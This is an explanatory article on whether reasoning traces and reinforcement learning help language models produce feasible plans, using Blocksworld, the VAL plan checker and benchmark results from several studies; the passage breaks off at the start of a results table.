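# Chain-of-thought and reinforcement learning for planning agents: do reasoning traces make plans feasible?

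## Feasible plans, reasoning traces and how each is checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For decades, specialised search programs called planners did this work. More recently, researchers have tried large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write a plan as they write any other text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This procedure does not guarantee that the plan will work. A route may run through a wall, an itinerary may exceed its budget, and a robot may be told to lift a box that has another box on top. A plan is feasible if it breaks none of its task's constraints.

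Developers now commonly use two methods, often together, to get better plans from language models. They have the model write out its reasoning before it commits to a plan, and they use reinforcement learning to train it on whether its plans succeed. It is hard to determine what the written reasoning contributes. The model might use it to find the plan, or it might only accompany a plan the model would have written anyway. Telling these apart requires an exact definition of a correct plan, which planning research has long had.

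### A planning problem with three blocks

The simplest formal setting is classical planning, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses to test language models. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts that become true (add effects) or false (delete effects). The task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given initial state to a state where the goal holds.

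The standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table. The hand has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a block on another block. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that gives language models planning problems in plain English, states that the hand can hold only one block at a time. It can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

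Take three blocks. A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have B on C, and where A ends up does not matter. This plan works:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | A is on B; A is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table, both clear |
| Put down A | The hand holds A | All three blocks are on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
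| Pick up B | B is on the table; B is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds B; A and C are on the table, both clear |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B; C is clear | B is on C; A and C are on the table; the hand is empty |

If the plan is cut off after its second action, both remaining actions can still be carried out, but the blocks end up side by side on the table instead of B on C. The shortened plan is therefore executable but not valid. The plan "pick up B, stack B on C" fails at its first action because A is still on B, so B is not clear. It fails even though its second action would have achieved the goal.

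Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, give the formal version of this distinction, and Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, restate it for language models. A plan with actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the initial state. The plan is executable if the preconditions of each aᵢ hold in sᵢ, where sᵢ₊₁ is what remains of sᵢ after one removes the delete effects of aᵢ and puts in its add effects. It is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in sₙ. (Planning researchers call the sequence of states the "trace" of the plan. Here the word always means the reasoning that a model writes.)

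A valid plan can be longer than necessary. For example, the plan in the table would still be valid if we added two steps at the start, picking up C and putting it down again.

The gap between the two measures can be large. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on example plans and then tested it on Blocksworld problems that needed longer plans than any it had trained on. They found that 23.5% of its plans were executable and 13.5% were valid. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle absent from the training data, 35% of its plans were executable but none solved the puzzle. Executability rates are also easy to inflate, because an empty plan breaks no rules. For this reason, Huang and colleagues counted only plans with more than three actions, which would exclude the two-action plan above.

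### What a plan checker does

Planning researchers write problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created in 1998 for a competition between planners. One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of facts and the actions. A second file describes the particular task: the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the action of picking up a block looks like this, with the delete effects marked by "not":

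```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Because everything about the problem is explicit, a program can check a plan without judging whether it looks sensible. The usual program is VAL, which Howey and colleagues first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL takes the domain file, the task file and a plan, and first checks that all three are well formed. It then simulates the plan from the initial state. For each action, it checks the preconditions and, if they all hold, applies the effects and moves to the next action. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal.

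One unmet precondition makes the plan invalid. For the hasty plan, VAL would find at the first action that "B is clear" is false. By default it reports only the failure. With more detailed output it also gives repair advice, which here would be to make "B is clear" true, without specifying which action should do so. An option described in King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* makes the program continue past a failed action, which helps show how much of a plan is wrong, although the plan still counts as failed.

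Language models often write their plans in English, so someone has to translate them before VAL can check them. Valmeekam and colleagues used templates for this and marked a response as incorrect if their program could not extract a reasonable plan from it, so some failures may come from format rather than planning. VAL also checks plans only against the domain file. If the file leaves out a constraint that exists in the real workshop or warehouse, VAL will pass plans that break it.

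### Why long plans are hard

Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right with probability 1 − ε. If errors at different steps are independent, and the plan succeeds only when every step is right, the probability of success over N steps is

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

Huang and colleagues give the usual illustration, in which a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has only about a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps. Its chance drops below one half at step 69. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would get through 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. On this calculation, a more accurate model can get through more steps, but its chance of success still falls with each one.

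The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct if and only if all N steps are correct, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states.

Errors were not independent in at least one set of measurements. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models lost track of the state during their reasoning 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. Under the second assumption, a run fails at its first mistake, so later mistakes don't change the outcome. The chance of a flawless run depends only on the error rate when every earlier step was correct. For a given average error rate, clustering lowers that rate and so leaves more runs with no errors.

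The second assumption probably matters more, because a model might detect a mistake and repair it. If a model with a 1% error rate repaired nine in ten of its errors before they invalidated the plan, its effective error rate would be 0.1%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps without an unrepaired error would rise from 37% to 90%. The model can repair a legal but useless move, such as stacking A on C, by adding a later action that takes A off again. An illegal move makes the finished plan infeasible whatever comes after it, so the model has to catch it before writing the plan down.

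A model can learn to flag wrong steps without producing more valid plans. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted wrong actions into the training plans, each followed by a marker that meant "discard this step". The trained model flagged about 98% of wrong steps, and about 88% of the steps it flagged were in fact wrong. But on the longer problems, 32.6% of plans were valid with this training and 35.0% without it. The inserted errors were artificial (actions taken from later in the same plan), so the model may have had little practice with its own mistakes.

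Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found something similar in 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures come only from failed runs, so they cannot show how often agents recover, and a language model did the annotation. They do suggest that a lack of evidence is not the main obstacle.

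Still, the 36.6% is not a forecast for current models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it one worked example. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, against 234 for the best conventional planner they tested. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. With 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, a plan of that length would be correct about three times in 100 million. An even chance of a correct plan would require roughly 99.96% accuracy per step.

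GPT-5 may really be that accurate, or it may have repaired mistakes before writing the plan. The plan may also repeat one short routine so many times that its steps are not independent chances for error. We cannot tell which explanation is right by checking the plan alone, because a valid plan looks the same in each case.

### Reasoning traces and the two kinds of training

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final plan. A prompt can ask for one, or training can make the model produce one unasked. In theory, traces should help. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model does a bounded amount of sequential computation for each token, however hard the problem is. By writing down intermediate results and reading them back, it can spend more steps on harder problems. A model can also discard errors in the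 trace so that they never reach the checker. For example, it can try "pick up B", find that A is in the way, and drop the idea.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example outputs. Each example is a problem followed by a reference plan, with or without a reasoning trace, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each next token. Training never executes the plan. The objective measures resemblance to the reference, so a near-copy with one error that makes it fail can score better than a different plan that works.

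In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final plan, and VAL's validation result can serve as the score. Two outputs with the same valid plan then get the same reward, even if the reasoning in one of them is nonsense. A process reward also scores individual steps.

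### What one can ask about a trace

Three questions about a planning model need separate answers: whether its reasoning is sensible, whether its plan is valid, and whether the reasoning produced the plan. Sensible reasoning followed by a valid plan does not establish that the reasoning produced it.

A reasoning trace is useful if writing it raises the share of feasible plans. One can measure this without reading the trace, by running the model on the same problems with and without a trace and comparing the share of plans that pass the checker. A trace could be useful merely because the extra tokens give the model more computation.

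A trace is valid if its steps are correct, whether or not the plan is valid. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking the steps mechanically, where the task allows it, rather than judging whether they seem plausible. Mechanical checks are possible in Blocksworld if the trace states its facts clearly enough for a program to test, and in mazes if the trace imitates a known search algorithm such as A*. Nwadike and colleagues' definition also requires the steps to agree with the final answer. It is better to omit that condition here because it would hide cases where a model reasons correctly but then gives a plan that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

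Does the plan depend on what the trace contains? This is faithfulness.

Correctness of the trace and validity of the plan can come apart in both directions. In the three-block problem (A on B, the goal B on C) all four combinations are possible:

| Trace | Final plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A is on B, so B is not clear. Once A is on the table, B can go on C." | Unstack A from B; put down A; pick up B; stack B on C | Correct trace, valid plan |
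| "A is on B, so B is not clear. Once A is on the table, B can go on C." | Pick up B; stack B on C | Correct trace, invalid plan |
| "A is on C, so C is not clear. Once A is on the table, B can go on C." | Unstack A from B; put down A; pick up B; stack B on C | Incorrect trace, valid plan |
| "Nothing is on B, so the hand can pick it up at once and put it on C." | Pick up B; stack B on C | Incorrect trace, invalid plan |

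A plan checker checks only the middle column, so it passes the valid plan with the incorrect trace as well as the one with the correct trace. An outcome reward would reinforce both traces equally.

The last combination is the most consistent after the first, in that the plan is exactly what one would do if the trace were true. The trace may well be faithful, and it explains why the plan fails. Nwadike and colleagues make the general point that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong.

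Conversely, a valid plan can follow a correct trace without depending on it. For example, a model might have seen so many small Blocksworld problems that it recognises a four-action problem and can write the plan from memory. If it has also learned that an explanation usually comes before a plan, it might write a correct explanation first. It would still produce the same four actions if that explanation were deleted or replaced with unrelated text. This case is harder to see because the trace contains no errors that a closer reading could find.

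An intervention can reveal it. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to affect the solution and checking whether the output changes as it should. In the first row, an experimenter could change "A is on B, so B is not clear" to "A is on C, so C is not clear", leave the problem itself alone, and let the model write its plan from there. A faithful model, meaning one that relies on the trace, should now begin with "unstack A from C". VAL will reject that plan because A is really on B. A model that ignores the trace will write the same valid plan as before.

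If the plan stays the same after an experimenter alters a sentence in the trace, that does not quite prove that the plan doesn't depend on the trace. The model may have checked the altered sentence against the problem statement, found it false and used the original facts, a kind of correction that would make long plans easier. If the model writes out the correction before the plan, the experimenter can test this explanation by altering the correction too. If it writes no correction and the plan is unchanged, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the experimenter needs further interventions, such as removing the whole trace.

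## Reasoning before answering: prompts and thinking mode

The simplest way to get a reasoning trace from a language model is to ask for one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few solved problems, with their intermediate steps written out, before the new one, and the model imitates them. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. Other researchers soon reported that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt with no examples also raised scores on some tasks. Many took these results to mean that a model can learn a procedure from a few demonstrations. If so, the examples should help with planning too, and should keep helping when the problems are larger than the ones demonstrated.

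### Worked examples and taller towers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld with GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the strongest models of the time, and checked the plans with VAL. Part of their study used an especially easy kind of problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block, then pick up and stack the others in order. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, so towers of 3 to 20 blocks need 4 to 38 actions. The worked examples for these problems showed towers of two and three blocks.

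The prompts differed in how general their advice was. The most general one added only "let's think step by step". The "progression proof" went through example plans much as VAL would, giving the current state before each action, the reason its preconditions hold, and the state it leads to. The "universal algorithm" prompt demonstrated a method that solves every Blocksworld problem, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. The "stacking" prompt kept only the building half of that method, since these problems need no unstacking. For comparison, some prompts showed example plans with no reasoning. These are the percentages of valid plans over 261 tower problems:

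| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Mixed Blocksworld examples, plans only | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Progression proof | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Tower examples, plans only | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Tower examples with stacking reasoning | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

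"Let's think step by step" did almost nothing. It gained five problems out of 261 for GPT-4-Turbo, three for GPT-4 and one for Claude 3 Opus. With the progression proof, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did worse than with no examples, even though the proof spells out everything VAL checks. Perhaps this is because it explains why each action is allowed without giving a rule for choosing one. (Fine-tuning on similar state descriptions is a separate method with its own results.)

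The stacking prompt did help. GPT-4 solved 8.8% of the problems after seeing tower plans alone and 59.3% after seeing them with the reasoning written out, so the reasoning made most of the difference. Stechly and colleagues write that only their most specific prompt came anywhere near this improvement. That overstates their results, because GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the universal algorithm, and Claude 3 Opus did better with that algorithm than with the stacking prompt.

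Their finding about size is more solid. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the number of blocks grew, and no prompt's gains lasted beyond a handful of blocks. The experimenters also tested each prompt on the full class of problems its method could solve, and the reasoning helped meaningfully only on the narrowest classes. The narrowest consisted of towers in alphabetical order, with B on A, C on B and so on, which a model can solve by adding the next letter until it runs out of blocks. In a general Blocksworld problem, the right action depends on where the blocks are, so copying the form of an example helps little.

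Two results on simpler tasks support this explanation. When GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words, worked examples raised its accuracy from 10% to 51%, but on long lists it tended to produce the right letters in the wrong order or number. It had learned what an answer looks like more reliably than how to compute one. The model also did almost as well when the reasoning in the examples was incorrect. It scored 48% on this task, and 97% rather than 99% on a task about whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips.

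The decline with size could also come from small errors adding up over a long plan, even in a model that had learned the method. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out with arithmetic expressions made of nested single-digit operations. There are only 118 such operations with a single-digit result, and every model they tested got all of them right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they concluded that it had not learned the procedure. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly. The 118 operations test neither skill, so the result shows that arithmetic was not the weak point but does not rule out errors in these other steps.

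Sampling more answers didn't help much either. The experimenters had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus produce five answers to each problem and took the most common plan, a method called self-consistency. For most problems, all five plans were different, so none was the most common. GPT-4-Turbo's score with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%.

### The same models with thinking on and off

Many newer models write a long trace even when the prompt has no worked examples. Several do so in a thinking mode that the user can switch off, so researchers can test the same model with and without a trace.

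Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran such a test. (Sukai Huang also led the 2024 experiments in which a small model learned to flag its wrong steps.) They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that splits planning into eight subtasks with 130 questions each, 1,040 in all. The questions come from 13 PDDL domains, and a program grades the answers. Applied to the three-block problem (A on B, B and C on the table, the goal B on C), they would look like this:

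| Subtask | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Unstack A from B; pick up C |
| Progression | What changes if the hand unstacks A from B? | The hand now holds A, and B is clear; A is no longer on B or clear, and the hand is no longer empty |
| Validation | Which action fails first in "pick up B, stack B on C"? | Pick up B |
| Justification | The plan starts by picking up C and putting it down again. What can one cut? | Those two actions |
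| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack A from B |
| Fact reachability | Which fact can never become true? | "A is on A", for example |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A, for example |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true in every valid plan? | "The hand holds B", for example |

The experiment used open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families with at most 27 billion parameters. In the direct condition, thinking was off and the examples in the prompt showed only answers. In the thinking condition, thinking was on and the examples included reasoning. In the scratchpad condition, the model worked inside an agent program called OpenCode and recorded its search in separate files for states to inspect, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers.

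On a set of 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B got 47.8% right when answering directly, 62.0% with thinking and 53.6% with the scratchpad. The scratchpad did no better than thinking for seven of the eight models that could use it. One failure with the scratchpad came in a logistics problem, where the model had to name an action that could never become possible, such as unloading a plane at a place with no airport. It inferred which places had airports from the plane's location, although the problem declared them explicitly, and then named a flight that was possible from the start. Its notes included a reminder to check whether other locations might be airports, but it never did.

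Because the weights stay the same, this comparison is better evidence of the trace's effect than a comparison between different models. It is still imperfect, since the examples and sampling settings changed along with the thinking mode, and each model answered each question only once.

### Two abilities and a product

To find out what thinking improved, Huang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. Each combination of a model and a condition counts as one test-taker. The version that they prefer gives every test-taker i two abilities, θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂, and every question j two difficulties, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂. The probability of a correct answer is

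pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Because the formula multiplies two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A test-taker with a 90% chance on the first factor and 10% on the second answers correctly 9% of the time, and raising the first to 100% would increase that only to 10%. The main alternative adds the abilities before converting them, pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂ − dⱼ), where dⱼ is a single difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

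The product with two abilities did best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. It predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, a real but small improvement over the 84.7% for a single ability. Products with three or four abilities predicted slightly better still. Using two abilities is a convenient way to describe these results, but the results give little reason to think that planning consists of exactly two skills.

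Applicability, progression and validation questions are hard mainly in what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, the dimension that concerns single actions and the changes they make. The two kinds of reachability question and the landmark questions are hard mainly in the other dimension, structural enumeration, because answering them means surveying what can happen over many possible sequences of actions.

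Thinking raised the first ability by an estimated 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. If a model starts with a 50% chance on each factor in the formula, thinking raises the first to about 86% and lowers the second to about 40%. The scratchpad raised the first by 1.97 and lowered the second by 1.19, which would reduce the second from 50% to 23%. These estimates are averages over quite different models and don't establish cause, but the raw scores for thinking are broadly consistent with them. Average accuracy on fact reachability was 28.5% with thinking and 29.1% across all conditions. On landmarks it was 29.3% with thinking and 24.5% across all conditions.

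A model mainly needs the first ability to write an executable plan, because each precondition concerns the state just before one action. It needs some of the second to avoid dead ends, where every action so far was legal but the goal can no longer be reached. Reasoning that improves only the first ability should raise the share of executable plans more than the share of valid ones. ACPBench-Hard doesn't test this prediction directly, because its questions don't ask for whole plans.

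The estimated effect of model size is +4.34 per unit of log size for the first ability and +0.07 for the second, but the second estimate does not mean that larger models are no better at reachability. Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking on, answered 56.9% of the fact-reachability questions correctly, about twice the average over all models. In the formula, a higher first ability can account for that improvement, because raising the first factor also raises the product. We can learn even less about differences between models from action reachability, because nearly all of them got almost every question wrong.

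A more specific prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. Explicitly asking for reasoning about landmarks, reachability and global paths raised accuracy on the reachability and landmark questions for most Qwen models but lowered it for all three Gemma models. The smaller Granite model gained 7.2 percentage points, while the larger one lost 2.3.

### Giving the model the missing list

Models that cannot survey the possible states themselves might still be able to use a survey they are given. Huang and colleagues used a conventional planning program to compute which facts are reachable and put the list into the prompt of Qwen3.5-27B. On fact reachability, accuracy rose from 55.4% with no list to 70.0% with the full one. A partial list lowered it to 36.9%. A false list that supported the wrong answer lowered it to about 23 points below the baseline, while irrelevant text of the same length made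 no difference. So the model's answers depended on the content of the added text. However, a model may treat a list in its prompt differently from its own trace.

When the model had to write a program to enumerate the states itself, its accuracy on fact reachability dropped to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. Across the whole benchmark, its program enumerated the states correctly for only 325 of 1,040 questions, but the model then answered all 325 correctly.

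This fits the idea that enumeration is the bottleneck, at least for fact reachability, but the idea fits the other subtasks less well. With full evidence, accuracy on landmarks was 52.3%, slightly below the 53.8% reached with thinking alone. Accuracy on action reachability rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, even though the model had a list of the reachable actions and only needed to name an action missing from it. Something other than enumeration must cause most of those failures.

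### What a probe can read from the hidden states

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the information for a right one. As it reads a question, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. They then asked the model whether the same answer was valid. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time.

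The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, and the other figures imply that the reverse happened in about 16%. The gap was largest on progression questions, where the probe reached 88% accuracy and was right while the model was wrong in 45% of cases. On landmarks and action reachability, the probe reached only about 58%, little better than chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that thinking helps more where the hidden states already separate good answers from bad ones.

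The difference between 66% and 50% is easy to overinterpret. The experimenters trained the probe on labelled answers, so it may rely on patterns that the model itself doesn't use. The average also includes Qwen models as small as 0.8 billion parameters. How the experimenters asked for judgments may have mattered too. Accuracy was about 85% on the benchmark's own yes-or-no questions about progression, which is hard to reconcile with the probe test, where at least 45% of judgments were wrong.

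The experimenters also found that the probe did not meaningfully predict which mistakes could be repaired. A full list of reachable facts repaired 14.3% of the mistakes on questions where the probe had also failed and 12.2% on questions where it had been right, no meaningful difference. The list would be expected to help more in the first group, where the information seemed to be missing. The probe results show that the hidden states contain some information about validity, but not that the model could use it to produce a better answer, let alone a feasible plan.

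### Frontier models on complete plans

None of the models in that study is among the strongest available, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. The tests by Corrêa and colleagues give a better idea of how far such models have come, at least on complete plans. They use 360 newly generated problems, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. Each model got the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist, and had one attempt without tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

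Corrêa and colleagues also made a version of every problem in which random strings replace all the names, so that "pick-up" might become "xqz7". This does not affect a conventional planner, which uses names only to tell things apart.

| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
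| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In 2024 GPT-4 had trouble building a tower from blocks that were already on the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 34 of the 45 large Blocksworld problems, five more than the best planner on that domain. In its traces, it often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the goal from there, which is the universal algorithm of Stechly and colleagues. The prompt did not demonstrate this algorithm, since its examples came from domains about carrying and delivering objects.

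The lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small, and some of it could be luck because each problem was attempted only once. In the Transport domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro even solved four more problems with random names than with real ones. Results also varied widely between domains. The model did best where a plan repeats the same few actions. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 problems, while the best planner solved 31. But in Rovers, where several planetary vehicles must divide the work, it solved only 16, while the best planner solved 34.

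Random names hurt the older models most. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved problems, DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths, and GPT-4.1 all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%. Its traces show it identifying Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport behind the random names, but never the other four domains. Recognising domains from their structure and remembering how to solve them can't explain most of its success, because its total fell by seven problems in the four recognised domains and by seven in the others. Recognition may still have helped, since its total in the recognised domains might have fallen further without it.

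Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They replaced more and more of the names for facts in Blocksworld but left the problems otherwise identical. Each problem could be solved in 12 actions or fewer. The share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or had unmet preconditions. A name like "clear" apparently helps a model apply a rule that the domain file already states in full.

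Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its performance on the renamed problems, but it wrote far more reasoning, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. This is consistent with the reasoning partly making up for the loss of familiar names, though a model might also write more on hard problems without benefiting from it. The planners typically need seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

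### Why progress between generations does not measure the trace

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 about four months apart in 2025, but GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues consider GPT-5's training on reasoning problems the likely cause. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning before answering, because that training changes the weights as well as the length of the trace, and the two models may also differ in size, data and other ways. The prompt probably widened the gap too, because it told every model to provide only the plan, which leaves little room for reasoning in a model that has no separate thinking phase.

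The obvious control would be to run GPT-5 on the same 360 problems with as little reasoning as it allows. This would measure how much GPT-5 relies on its trace, but not how much a trace would help models in general, because a model trained to reason in a trace may do worse without one than a model trained to answer immediately.

Results for later models show how much such details can matter. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on plain-English planning problems from PlanBench, which are much smaller than those of Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of the problems, depending on the domain, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% and GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. It would be strange if GPT-5.4 were so much worse at planning than GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model. It may have reasoned less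 before answering. The scoring may also have played a part, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan corresponded to a reference solution, and a planning problem can have many valid plans. However, the same judge accepted nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's plans.

La Malfa and colleagues report success rates of 90% to 100% when GPT-5.4 only had to translate the problem into PDDL and an external planner did the planning. *LeanPlan* (2026) divides the work similarly. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic, a program that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a conventional search uses it to find the plan. VAL accepted every plan the search returned. This is good evidence of the model's ability to program, but it doesn't test whether the model's own plans would be feasible.

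*Sanzaru* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, varying only how much Qwen-3.8-Flash could think. It uses a different kind of task, though, in which teams of agents must act together with unequal information and limited communication. Over 216 episodes, the teams succeeded 20.4% of the time with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

The types of failure also changed. With the cap, fewer teams ran out of time (41 episodes instead of 75), but slightly more took a wrong action (109 instead of 97). A little thinking made the teams more likely to act, but their actions were no more accurate. With no cap, 87 episodes failed. The team never acted in 51 of those, so at most 36 ended in a wrong action. Longer traces therefore reduced wrong actions in this case, though the result covers only one model on one task.

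Even where a trace helps, it may not be the best use of computing time if a plan checker is available. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), which concerns robots that must choose both actions and movements, points out that a model without thinking might produce one valid plan, along with many invalid ones for the checker to discard, in less time than a thinking model needs for a single valid plan. Whether this saves time depends on how often the direct answers are right, and for a long plan that rate can be very close to zero.

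## Training models on written-out reasoning steps

Supervised fine-tuning can make a particular way of reasoning habitual, which prompting alone cannot do. Planning suits this method because a program can produce the reasoning for the training examples. Given a PDDL problem and a valid plan, the program simulates the plan and notes at each step what the action requires, what it changes, or how many actions remain. The notes go between the plan's actions, and the model learns to predict both.

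Training a model on written-out reasoning steps might help it plan in two ways. To predict these steps, the model has to learn the rules of the domain as well as which actions tend to follow each other. When it later writes its own plan, it can use the reasoning it has already written to choose the next action. However, the reasoning makes the output longer, and a mistake in it can cause errors in every later action.

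### One step in four formats

In the December 2024 experiments with Qwen2-7B, Huang and colleagues tested two formats. With Goal CoT (CoT is short for chain of thought), the model repeats the goal and the number of remaining actions before each action. With State CoT, it writes the action's preconditions before the action and its effects afterwards. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, used a fuller format as part of a training method called PDDL-Instruct. In the three-block problem (A on B, B and C on the table, the goal B on C), the first step would look roughly like this:

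| Format | First step |
|---|---|
| Plan only | Unstack A from B. |
| Goal CoT | My goal is to have B on C. Actions left: 4. Unstack A from B. |
| State CoT | I can only unstack A from B if A is on B, A is clear and my hand is empty. Unstack A from B. Once I unstack A from B, I am holding A and B is clear. |
| PDDL-Instruct | State: A is on B; B and C are on the table; A and C are clear; the hand is empty. Proposed action: unstack A from B. A is on B: true. A is clear: true. The hand is empty: true. The action is applicable. Add: the hand holds A; B is clear. Delete: A is on B; A is clear; the hand is empty. New state: the hand holds A; B and C are on the table and clear. |

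Despite its name, State CoT gives the conditions for an action without writing out the state or saying whether the conditions hold. Huang and colleagues chose this shorter form because full states in English could take up too much memory. In this form, the action is already fixed by the time the model writes "I can only unstack A from B if". PDDL-Instruct also proposes an action early, but it then compares each precondition with a written state, which can show that the action is impossible.

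The number in Goal CoT is meant as a rough guide to progress, like the distance estimates that conventional planners use. But in a reference plan it falls by one with every action, so after the first estimate a model can get each new number by subtracting one, even if its plan has gone wrong.

### Legal plans that go nowhere

Huang and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They tested it on 200 new problems per domain, some with plans in the same range and others with plans of 17 to 32 actions. They also tested it on two domains absent from training, the Tower of Hanoi and a warehouse domain called Storage, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. The last test used versions of Blocksworld and Logistics in which everything had a misleading name.

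In most versions they also shuffled the sentences that describe the actions, the initial state and the goal, so that the model couldn't rely on where a fact appeared. The model trained with shuffling alone is therefore the right baseline for both kinds of reasoning. These are the average percentages for the longer plans and the unseen domains:

| Training | Longer: valid | Longer: executable | Unseen: valid | Unseen: executable |
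|---|---|---|---|---|
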